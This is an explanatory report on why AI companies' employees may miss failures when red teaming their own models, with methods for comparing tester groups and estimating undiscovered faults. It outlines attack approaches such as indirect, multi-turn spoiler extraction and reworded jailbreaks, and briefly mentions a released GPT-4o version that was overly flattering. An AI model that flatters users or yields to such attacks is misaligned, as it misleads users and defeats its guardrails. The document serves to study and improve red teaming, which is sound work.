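# Blind spots when AI companies' employees red team their own models

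## What employee red teaming is and what counts as a blind spot

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it fail, to find its flaws. The term comes from the military, where a red team played the enemy and attacked its own side's plans. Cybersecurity teams adopted the practice for staged break-ins, and AI companies borrowed it from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, stresses in *What is Red Teaming?* that the target can be a whole product, including its data and infrastructure, not only the text a model writes. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, and found that most exercises follow the same four steps. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and then analyses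 what they produced so that the developer can repair this system and test the next one.

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the companies that built the leading AI systems did most of the red teaming themselves, and red teams had missed various faults. Employees are convenient testers because they are already on the payroll and can use a model before its release. But people who share an employer, and often a profession and a working language, may think of the same attacks and overlook the same failures.

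### One exercise from instruction to finding

In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot evaluation, ARIA, that included chatbots meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Red teamers had to make the chatbots reveal twists, endings or other key events (NIST, 2025). NIST used spoilers as a harmless stand-in for information that a model should withhold, such as personal data or company secrets.

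The chatbot could also fail by withholding something harmless, such as the other shows the lead actors have appeared in. A guardrail is training or a filter meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and NIST counts a violation when the model either reveals prohibited content or withholds permitted content.

NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* advised testers to learn where the boundaries lay, to approach a spoiler indirectly (for example, through fill-in-the-blank questions), to build up over several turns, and to try unusual cases such as culturally specific references. Testers then typed messages and read the replies. Each input or conversation meant to produce a failure is an attack, even if its tone is friendly; as Singh and colleagues point out, a system can misbehave even when nobody is being malicious. Afterwards the testers filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks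 they had tried, how many had worked and what strategy they had used. A spoiler counted as a finding only after annotators had read the recorded dialogue and decided whether the guardrail had held.

Deciding whether a chatbot has violated a guardrail takes judgement. The pilot produced 508 annotated dialogues, from scripted tests and ordinary use as well as red teaming. In the uncalibrated decisions that NIST reports, annotators found a violation in 185 cases and no violation in 445, and could not tell in another 111. Annotators who struggle to judge spoilers and recipes will presumably struggle more with political bias or medical advice.

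### Who the testers are and whom they answer to

Four groups of testers recur in published exercises. In-house teams are employees of the company that built the model. Crowdworkers are recruited through a labour platform and paid by the task or the hour, usually without being asked for special expertise; *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) relied on them heavily. Domain experts know a particular profession, science, language or culture well. Public participants join contests, bounties or events that people outside the company can enter with few conditions. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) makes a similar distinction between expert and general-public teams. According to the profile, public exercises can work better with large groups, and the quality of the results is related to the team's background and expertise.

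Evaluations also differ in how independent they are of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places them on a spectrum from first party (in-house) through second party (contracted) to third party (independent). Other papers define these categories differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts both customers and colleagues from another team in the same company as second parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a consultant hired by the developer a third party, although the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. The *FLARE-AI* spectrum is the most useful for a question about employees because it is based on who employs the tester.

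A tester's place on one scale doesn't determine their place on the other, as the early testing of GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 shows. OpenAI, the model's developer, recruited 41 outside specialists in fields from nuclear risk to education, who were both domain experts and second-party testers. Microsoft wanted to use the model in its Bing chatbot. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it gathered more than 20 of its own specialists in law, policy, security, engineering and other fields to test the model, and later more than 50 to test the chatbot. They were also domain experts, but they were an in-house team when testing Microsoft's own chatbot. Crowdworkers can be second-party testers if the developer pays them, or third-party testers if a university pays them to test somebody else's model.

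Access varies separately from both, and *Pragmatic auditing* treats it as its own dimension. In its account, internal auditors can see or request any information they need, and so can some outside auditors, such as those working under a certification scheme.

### Blind spots and bad luck

Every red team misses faults, some of them through bad luck. More attempts make these misses less likely. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault in the television chatbot, independently of the other attempts. The chance of missing the fault in all n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 attempts and under 1% for 500. But if the fault appears only when somebody writes in Nigerian Pidgin, and nobody on the team can, each attempt has practically no chance of finding it, and even 500 attempts barely improve the team's odds.

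The Pidgin fault is a blind spot, a failure class that a group systematically misses, so the same group would seldom find it by testing for longer. All failures with the same underlying fault belong to one failure class, which counts once however many attacks reveal it.

Adding people to a red team helps only if they differ from the people already on it. If one person in ten would think of a certain question, ten people picked at random have about a 65% chance of including such a person. Ten colleagues with the same training may include no one who would think of it, and adding ten more like them may not help. When a red team reports no findings, readers can't tell which kind of miss occurred, or whether there was anything to miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a failure to find risks does not mean that they are low, since bugs often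 escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources.

Blind spots can arise at several points in red teaming. Testers may never try a particular attack, or they may try it and see nothing wrong with the model's answer. *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, found that annotators were more sensitive to stereotypes and hate speech about a demographic group when they belonged to that group themselves. Testers may also recognise a failure that someone then keeps out of the report.

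Scoring a team raises a further difficulty, because several different quantities can pass for thoroughness. The success rate is the share of attacks that judges accept as real failures. The diversity of a team's attacks is how much the attacks differ from each other, and the diversity of its failures is how much the failures do. Novelty is how much a finding differs from what the developer or the public already knew. In this invented example, two teams test the television chatbot:

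| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 200 |
| Kinds of attack | 20 | 3 |
| Accepted failures | 80 | 10 |
| Success rate | 40% | 5% |
| Failure classes | 1 | 5 |
| Classes new to the developer | 0 | 4 |

Team A tried twenty tricks, and all 80 of its successes exposed the same fault, which the developer already knew about. Team B mostly asked ordinary viewer questions. It seldom succeeded, but it found five separate faults, including a cast list that reveals the ending and a refusal to name the lead actor's other shows. Team A had a higher success rate and more varied attacks, but the developer learned more from Team B. NIST's briefing accordingly lists the number and types of vulnerabilities separately from the success rate. The ideal measure would be coverage, the share of important failures that a test has found, but calculating it requires a full list of those failures,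 which nobody has.

### Why employees might miss more, or less

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a critique that in-house teams fall short on coverage because they lack sufficient blinding, because they favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name, or because their members are too alike. Blinding, a term from experimental science, means keeping people ignorant of things that could influence them, which here might include the company's newest defences or the result it hopes for. Kennedy and colleagues present this as an existing critique that they designed public exercises to address, not as something they had measured. Longpre and colleagues add that there are far more potential evaluators outside a company than inside it, and that its staff represent only part of the relevant perspectives and expertise.

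Such blind spots could have several causes, each producing a different pattern of misses. If the cause is shared culture or training, employees should mostly miss harms that take social or professional knowledge to notice, and a colleague with a different background should catch these as well as an outsider would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes dividing the work this way, with policy experts spotting regulatory conflicts and ethicists spotting clashes of values. Practice seems to lag behind. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that harm depends on law, language and culture, but none reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. The interviews do not show which failures they missed as a result.

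For language, the prediction is narrower. Employees should miss failures mainly in the languages that nobody on the team speaks, and adding one fluent colleague should prevent many of these misses. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that red teamers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and that standard red-teaming test sets are exclusively in English. A developer whose team doesn't speak these languages therefore has few other ways to find failures in them.

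If inside knowledge causes blind spots, employees would test the defences they know about and the harms on the company's list, and they would miss harms that aren't on it. Hiring people from other backgrounds would then help little if they got the same briefing, and outsiders who got it should begin to miss the same things.

Assigned scope, rather than habits of thought, can also produce a similar pattern. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. One, at a large social media platform, described a team of four in which each member monitored a different list of keywords and discussion did not go beyond the lists. If scope is the cause, the same employees should find more once a manager lets them choose what to test.

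Finally, incentives are likely to keep the company from hearing or publishing everything its testers see. Another interviewee recalled that furious managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, referring to the defenders. He worked for an outsourcing firm, however, not in-house. If this kind of pressure is the main cause of blind spots, contracted testers should have the same ones as employees, while independent testers should not.

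The opposing view is that employees are best placed to test a model because they know the system best and have the deepest access to it. Microsoft's specialists tested GPT-4 before Microsoft had added any safeguards, then tested the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds, where they still found risks that were not on their list from the first stage. Outsiders who can test only the finished product cannot see what the model would do without its filters. If this view is right, employees should find more faults than outsiders in the same number of hours, especially faults deep in the system, and their lead should shrink once outsiders get equal access.

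Both cases may be partly right. Bengio and colleagues observe that teams outside the companies have limited access but can bring distinct insights. The software company Salesforce credits its employees with diverse perspectives, but one of its directors, Sarah Tan, says that internal or external red teaming alone may miss blind spots. Outsiders also have biases. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of red teamers introduced some, and that the choice probably influenced how they interpreted certain risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. To show that employees have a blind spot, a study therefore has to show that they miss more than another group would, or miss different things.

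### The comparison that would settle the matter

An experiment could answer that question if the testers were the only thing that varied. The organiser would freeze one version of a model and give it to an in-house team and to equally large groups of crowdworkers, domain experts and members of the public, with the same hours, access and written instructions. A single panel would judge all the conversations, with names and affiliations removed, to decide which failures were real and sort them into classes. If the employees missed a class that another group found, they would get more hours. If they then found it, they had probably missed it the first time through bad luck. Otherwise, it was probably a blind spot. To separate the causes of blind spots, half of each group could work from the developer's list of harms and half from an open brief. Equal access would remove the advantage that employees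 are supposed to have, so a further run would have to give each group its usual access.

These conditions are strict because each can change the result by itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence the outcome, including which risks the exercise covers. The number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can do so too. When a public exercise finds failures that a company's staff missed, the wording of the instructions may be the reason. *STAR* offers a partial remedy by building instructions from set parameters, which makes comparisons between exercises that do the same more reliable.

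Published exercises rarely meet the standard. The two GPT-4 efforts both used specialists and the same underlying model, but Microsoft's first team had an open brief and a raw model, while OpenAI's experts worked in areas that OpenAI had selected and also saw versions with safeguards under development. The Frontier Model Forum's account of the two efforts mentions no common judges and gives no list of failures that would let a reader work out how much the findings overlapped. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* could only raise the possibility that more domain experts would have produced attacks missing from its data. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of real-world cases that came mostly from companies, had to base its conclusions on what those companies had disclosed. Most of the available evidence thus comes from exercises that differ in several respects at once,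 so it can show that a group found something new, but seldom that the group's make-up was the reason.

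## Measuring whether two groups of testers find different failures

Even when an in-house team and an outside team test the same frozen model under the same rules, their reports are hard to compare. One team may list every conversation that went wrong while the other gives a single example of each problem, and one may have worked twice as many hours. The organiser can correct for these differences afterwards, but only with a complete record of what both teams did.

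### Recording every attempt

Testers tend to save only the attacks that worked, but the organiser needs a log of every attempt, with the full conversation, the time it took and the tester's verdict. A failure class can be missing from a team's report because the team never tried the right attack, because the attack failed on that occasion, or because the tester read a harmful answer and thought it was fine. The log lets the organiser tell these cases apart.

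A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once can work on the next try. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) defines a hidden failure as a prompt that produces no failure in its first five answers but at least one when researchers collect many more. For one of the paper's two test sets, researchers collected another 150 answers per prompt. If a prompt produces a failure 2% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that five answers contain no failures, but only about a 5% chance that 150 answers contain none.

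Two teams can send the same prompt and, by chance, only one of them sees the model fail. Rerunning both teams' attacks many times on the same version of the model removes most of this randomness. If the judges read all the answers, including those the testers considered harmless, they will also catch failures that a team triggered without noticing.

### Sorting failures into classes

Raw counts of failures mislead because a single fault can cause thousands of them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson put 27 programs that did the same job through a million tests and traced the 18,962 failures to 45 faults in the code. One program failed 9,656 times because of three faults, while another failed 883 times but had seven faults to repair.

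Red teamers inflate their counts in a similar way, because the easiest way to repeat a successful attack is to reword it. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that many variants of the same jailbreak (an attack that gets a model past its guardrails) can add up to a good score on raw discoveries.

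Wording is a poor guide to which failures belong together. Here are three invented questions to the television chatbot:

| Question | Failure | Underlying fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who dies in the last episode | Names the detective | Answers direct questions about deaths |
| 2. Does the detective survive | Answers no | Answers direct questions about deaths |
| 3. Who appears in the last episode | Gives a cast list without the detective | Does not check cast lists for spoilers |

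Questions 1 and 2 expose the same fault, although the only word they share is "the". Changing one word of Question 1 gives Question 3, which exposes a different fault. A team that asked Questions 1 and 2 in a hundred different ways would have found only one kind of failure.

To sort failures consistently, the organiser needs a codebook, a written list of classes, each with a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to decide whether a failure is new. The simplest is to fix the categories in advance, but developers may not know them all. Another is to count a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. A computer can also compare the failure with earlier ones and label it new if none is similar enough.

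The test based on fixes comes closest to the idea of a failure class, but it is the hardest for outsiders to apply because often only the developer can say what a fix would cover. Automated sorting is quicker, but someone has to choose how similar failures must be to count as the same class. Li and colleagues had a language model describe the failures in about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, then grouped the descriptions by similarity and got 538 classes. A looser threshold would have produced fewer.

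A codebook can also classify each finding in several ways. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for red teaming AI agents, classifies findings separately by consequence, method of attack and entry point, such as an email or an attached file. Separate classifications help in comparing teams, because employees and outsiders may find the same faults by different methods.

The coders who sort the failures into classes shouldn't know which team found which failure. A coder who expects outsiders to be original may put their failures in new classes while merging similar ones from employees. The organiser should shuffle the failures, remove names and dates, and replace company jargon with neutral summaries. Two coders then sort the failures separately and settle their disagreements before anyone restores the names.

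They also need a strict rule for deciding when two teams have found the same failure. Epidemiologists face the same problem when two agencies keep lists of disease outbreaks. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden*, a study of norovirus from seafood in England, matched records by establishment and location and required the dates to be within two weeks of each other. For red teaming, the rule could be that two failures match if one fix would stop both.

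Coders' overall impressions of the variety in each team's findings are not a good substitute. According to earlier research that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reviews, people tend to confuse the diversity of a set of texts with their quality.

### Comparing teams at equal hours

A team that works longer will usually find more classes of failure. Subsampling can correct for this. The organiser draws sessions at random from the longer effort until their total length matches that of the shorter one, counts the classes found in them, repeats this many times and averages the counts.

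If all the sessions are equally long, there is also an exact formula. A class that turned up in k of a team's N sessions has this chance of turning up in n sessions drawn at random:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sessions out of N. Adding up these chances for all the team's classes gives the number of classes to expect from n sessions.

Suppose an in-house team held ten sessions and found 12 classes of failure, while an outside team held four sessions of the same length and found eight. Six of the in-house classes appeared in one session each, four in two sessions and two in five. The chances that such classes would appear at least once in four randomly chosen in-house sessions are 40%, 67% and 98%, so the in-house team would have found about 6 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.98 ≈ 7 classes in four sessions. The in-house team found more classes in total, but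 slightly fewer than the outside team for the same amount of work.

The unit drawn should be a whole session, because one attempt often builds on the previous one. If one gifted tester may account for most of a team's findings, it is better to draw testers instead of sessions. The method can't correct for differences in preparation, because logs of testing hours don't record the experience an employee has gained from months of working with the model.

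Total testing time should also be equal when the question is whether to mix groups. In software engineering, perspective-based reading has several reviewers read a document from different viewpoints, such as a user's and a designer's. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) explain in *Are the perspectives really different* that the method assumes this combination finds more defects than the same amount of reading from a single viewpoint. Likewise, 80 hours of testing by a mixed red team should be compared with 80 hours by employees alone. If the employees worked only 40 hours, the mixed team might have found more failures because it had more time.

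### Diversity, novelty and overlap

Sorting failures by hand is slow, so researchers often measure the text of the attacks directly. One common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance between them is 1 − cos(a, b), which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The diversity of a set of n attacks is then the average distance over all its pairs:

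average pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the three television questions have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The distance is 0.2 between questions 1 and 2, 0.4 between 1 and 3, and 1 between 2 and 3, so the average is about 0.53.

Self-BLEU measures shared wording instead. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a reference translation. For self-BLEU, the other texts in the set serve as the references:

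self-BLEU = (1 / n) × Σ BLEU(xᵢ, all the other texts)

A high score means repetitive wording, so some researchers report 1 − self-BLEU as diversity. BLEU usually compares phrases of up to four words, but this example uses only single words and pairs for simplicity. Five of the six words in question 1 occur in the other two questions, as do three of its five word pairs. BLEU combines these shares as √(5/6 × 3/5) ≈ 0.71. Question 3 also scores 0.71, and question 2 scores 0 because it shares no word pairs with the others. The average is about 0.47.

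By this measure, questions 1 and 3 are near-duplicates and question 2 is the novel one, although only question 3 exposes a different fault. The invented embeddings correctly place questions 1 and 2 closest together, but real embeddings might not. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that diverse embeddings do not necessarily mean diverse attack styles or risk categories.

Both measures have technical weaknesses too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared news articles, human summaries and summaries by six language models. An embedding-based similarity score stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 for all of them and did not separate human from machine writing. Several other scores depended heavily on text length, and the paper concludes that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ.

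The number of texts also matters, because each added text is another chance of a match. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had 2,598 questions from human testers, so it took the same number from each automated method and scored each question against 1,000 others. Both kinds of measure are still in use. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports self-BLEU and embedding distances for its automated attacks.

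Novelty compares an attack with a list of known attacks. A simple measure is its distance to the nearest one:

novelty(x) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(x, k) over all known attacks k

If the developer already knew questions 1 and 3, question 2 would have a novelty of 0.2, its distance to question 1. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead uses the average similarity to a reference set. Here the average distance would be 0.6, which makes question 2 look quite new even though it is close to a known attack. When the list of known attacks is long, averaging over the few nearest ones is a reasonable compromise.

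The result also depends on whose list of earlier findings is used for comparison. Outsiders can usually check their findings only against public attacks, so the developer may already know about a finding that looks new to them. To measure what an outside team added, the developer has to finalize its internal list before the test begins and show it to the judges.

Once the coders have sorted the failures, simpler measures are available. The Gini-Simpson index, which *ASPIRE* uses, is the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different classes:

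Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of findings in class k

A team whose 80 failures all come from one fault scores 0, while a team with ten failures, two in each of five classes, scores 0.8. *ASPIRE* adds Shannon entropy, a related measure that is more sensitive to rare classes. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate. A high success rate can hide repetitive attacks. An automated method that Perez and colleagues tried drew offensive answers to over 40% of its questions, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

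None of these scores reveals whether two teams found the same things. That takes the overlap, the number of classes both teams found divided by the number that either found:

overlap = shared classes / (classes of team 1 + classes of team 2 − shared classes)

If one team finds 40 classes of failure and another finds 50, and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 80 distinct classes, or 12.5%. Overlap can also be low when one team adds nothing new. If a team finds only five classes, all of them among another team's 50, the overlap is 10%. The organiser should therefore also report how many classes each team found that the other did not.

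Two similar teams will not find all the same classes of failure, so the overlap between employees and outsiders needs a baseline. One option is to split the employees into two random halves and measure the overlap between them, then measure each half's overlap with an equally large group of outsiders who tested for the same number of hours. If the halves overlap no more with each other than with the outsiders, there is little sign that working for the company made the employees' findings alike.

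### Estimating what nobody found

Two teams can find mostly different failures and still miss most of those a model has. One way to gauge what a team has yet to find is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next attempt will reveal a new class of failure. The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of attempts the team has made and f₁ is the number of classes it has found exactly once. If it has found four classes exactly once in 400 attempts, the estimate is 1%.

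This estimate applies only to more attempts of the same kind, which makes it useful for detecting blind spots. At 1% per attempt, another 400 attempts by the same employees should reveal at most about four new classes of failure. If outsiders find 15 new classes in 400 attempts, bad luck probably doesn't explain why the employees missed them.

For the same reason, a low estimate from employees is no evidence that users will meet few new failures. Li and colleagues build on the Good-Turing idea to help developers decide when to stop testing. Their guarantee requires test inputs that match real use or differ from it in a known way, but nobody knows exactly how a red team's attacks differ from what users will type. Even with representative inputs, their method needed an average of 3,045 coding sessions to establish that the chance of a new class in the next session was below 10%.

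*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) distinguishes the probability of meeting something unseen from the number of unseen classes. A model could have a hundred undiscovered faults so rare that the next attempt will almost certainly miss them all. To estimate their number, researchers can use capture-recapture, a method from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later set the traps again. If many animals in the second catch have marks, the population is probably small. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers began using the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults reviewers had missed.

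For red teaming, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of classes that two teams find, m the number they share and N the unknown total. Assume that the teams work independently and that all classes are equally easy to find. The second team should then find the same share of the first team's classes as of all classes, so m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, which gives N ≈ n₁n₂/m. Chapman's version corrects a bias in small samples and still works when the teams share nothing:

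N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, an in-house team finds 40 classes. The organiser compares it first with a second in-house team and then with an outside team:

| | With second in-house team | With outside team |
|---|---|---|
| Classes each team found | 40 and 38 | 40 and 50 |
| Shared classes | 30 | 10 |
| Different classes found | 48 | 80 |
| Overlap | 62.5% | 12.5% |
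| Estimated total | 41 × 39 / 31 − 1 ≈ 51 | 41 × 51 / 11 − 1 ≈ 189 |
| Share of estimated total found | 95% | 42% |

With only the in-house results, the company would conclude that about three classes remained undiscovered. That is wrong, since the first in-house team and the outsiders together found 80. The in-house estimate would also look precise, because the usual formula gives it a standard error of about 2 classes, compared with about 42 for the estimate with the outside team. The standard error measures only chance variation, so it doesn't account for both in-house teams missing the same classes.

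The estimate of 189 may also be wrong. A model with exactly 100 failure classes could produce both estimates. Suppose employees can't see half of the classes. Two in-house teams that find 40 and 38 of the other 50 would share about 30, and the formula would give about 51. Now suppose an in-house team and an outside team find 40 and 50 of the 100 classes. If they worked independently, they would share about 20, and the estimate would be close to 100. If the organiser instead told the outsiders to concentrate on areas that the employees had neglected, the teams might share only 10, and the estimate would nearly double to 189.

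Shared blind spots lower the estimate, and deliberately different search areas raise it. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same two effects in disease records. Hospital practitioners often supply the diagnoses for one database and also notify the others, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate of cases is too low. Two red teams with the same briefing have a similar problem. According to the review, researchers need at least one additional source to check whether the existing ones are independent, and it recommends using three or more.

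Employees and outsiders can also miss the same classes of failure because those classes are hard to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 reviews of a document with 30 defects for each of 48 combinations of defects and reviewers. With two equally good reviewers and only easy defects, Chapman's formula had a median error of zero. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard to find, its median estimate for the same reviewers was 53% too low. It was still the best of the six methods in the study for deciding whether to review a document again.

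Results from real reviews are also discouraging when there are few reviewers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers, and Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) gave the same warning after a fuller study in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*.

When the overlap is small, the coders' decisions can change the estimate a great deal. If they decided that five of the ten shared classes in the example were different faults, the estimate would rise from 189 to almost 350. Five more matches would lower it to about 130. An organiser who publishes such an estimate should therefore include the codebook and show how the result changes under stricter and looser matching.

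### Why separate teams may not be independent

Knight and Leveson's experiment shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. They tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. This makes a system much more reliable if the versions fail independently, because two versions would then seldom fail on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that the idea has attracted new interest now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

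In Knight and Leveson's experiment, nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

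Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

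Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had followed a casual process, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They added that their own experiment had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students' programs failed in only 0.07% of tests on average, and that their critics' experiment was also small by industry standards and had not tested for independence. They argued that counting identical faults was not enough because different faults can make programs fail on the same input.

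The reply also cites a larger NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. The objection about size still has some merit, since Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and said it might not extend to others.

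Programmers making the same mistakes is also not quite the same as testers missing the same faults, though the reply gives some evidence that the two are connected. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who design tests are prone to the same errors as people who write programs.

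If this carries over to red teaming, hiring outsiders will not by itself make two teams independent. In the 1986 experiment, programs from the two universities shared faults even though the groups were 3,000 miles apart. A program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience tended to fail on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with none.

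## How working for the developer can narrow the search

Testers from different organisations may share some blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes, but working for the developer could add others. Employees know how their colleagues built the model, test what their managers choose, and depend on the company for their pay and careers.

These influences can act at different stages. A failure can survive a red-teaming exercise because nobody looks for it, because testers look but don't find it, because they find it but it never reaches the report, or because the company reads the report and doesn't fix it. Users end up with the same faulty model each time, but the records of the exercise differ:

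| What went wrong | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Not looking | No attempts to cause this class of failure |
| Not finding | Attempts, but none that the tester marked as a failure |
| Not reporting | A failure in the tester's log that is missing from the report |
| Not fixing | A reported failure that the released model still produces |

A flaw in a released model reflects a blind spot of the testers only if they didn't look for it or didn't find it. Someone who sees only the released model can't tell whether that happened and may blame the testers for a manager's decision. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o even though some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off.

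### Inside knowledge

One of the 17 people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China said red teamers who know how a model was trained look for bugs along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". Ren and colleagues compare this trap to a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. They argue that employees develop cognitive biases and follow predictable paths when they work closely with the defenders, who are often the people who trained the model.

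Suppose the developer of the television chatbot has trained it to refuse questions about deaths. A tester who knows this may spend a whole day rewording such questions, while one who doesn't may ask for a cast list and find the fault there.

But the interviewee was a university researcher, so he was describing employees from the outside. Of the 17 participants, eight worked in-house at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outsourcing firms, one was an engineer at a government research institute and one was an outside expert in risk management. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues recruited the first participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others, so the sample may not represent red teamers in China, let alone those at American companies. They also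 had no attack logs to check the participants' accounts against.

Knowledge can also lead testers to skip attacks that they assume their colleagues have blocked. The risk-management expert, who tested a government chatbot, recalled a manager telling the team to use their imaginations because the engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. That assumption is risky because a fix may stop one wording of an attack and not another, and a later version of the model may lose the fix. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams often feel pressure to invent something new when they should be testing known weaknesses thoroughly. Testers could therefore miss old attacks, which would score close to zero on any measure of novelty.

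Some employees both attack the model and help to defend it. One in-house red teamer described a normal day of researching threats, simulating attacks, writing up the results and suggesting improvements to other departments. An engineer at a fashion company attacked her company's app and then worked out where and how to fix it. People in such roles know the defences well, but they may be slow to suspect a defence they recommended.

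The organiser could look for this effect by labelling each attempt in the log with the defence it targets and comparing long-serving employees with new recruits. If inside knowledge narrows the search, the longest-serving employees' attempts should cluster most around the defences they know. Clustering alone is weak evidence, because a company usually builds its strongest defences against the harms it fears most, and testing those areas heavily may be sensible. Stronger evidence would be a class of failure that unbriefed testers attempt often but briefed testers rarely attempt.

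The same knowledge can also widen a search. An engineer who knows that the safety training included very few examples in a certain language can target that language, while an outsider would have to guess where to attack. Ren and colleagues' interviews can't establish which effect is stronger.

### Assigned scope

An employee may be able to imagine a failure but never test for it because that is someone else's job or no one's. For example, the social media team divided a list of keywords among its four members. The risk-management expert had a longer list, with four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms, and he wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A team could work through such a list carefully and still miss every harmful answer that contains none of its terms.

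Definitions of harm narrow the search in a similar way. A product manager at a company that makes AI for schools told Ren and colleagues that his team usually described subtly misleading content as "not good" rather than harmful. He wanted red teamers to look for it anyway, because the users were children. The red teamers in the study gave vague answers when interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, and few used research on real users to decide what to look for.

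Managers can also decide who tests a subject. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said her managers had gradually given all the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, partly because they believed the work was affecting the men's health. If men and women notice different problems in such material, the company has lost the men's perspective.

Testers can inherit a narrow scope without instructions from a manager. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* gives examples from 22 practitioners who create or reuse sets of adversarial prompts. All of them and their red-teaming collaborators came from computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so working for a developer can't explain their habits.

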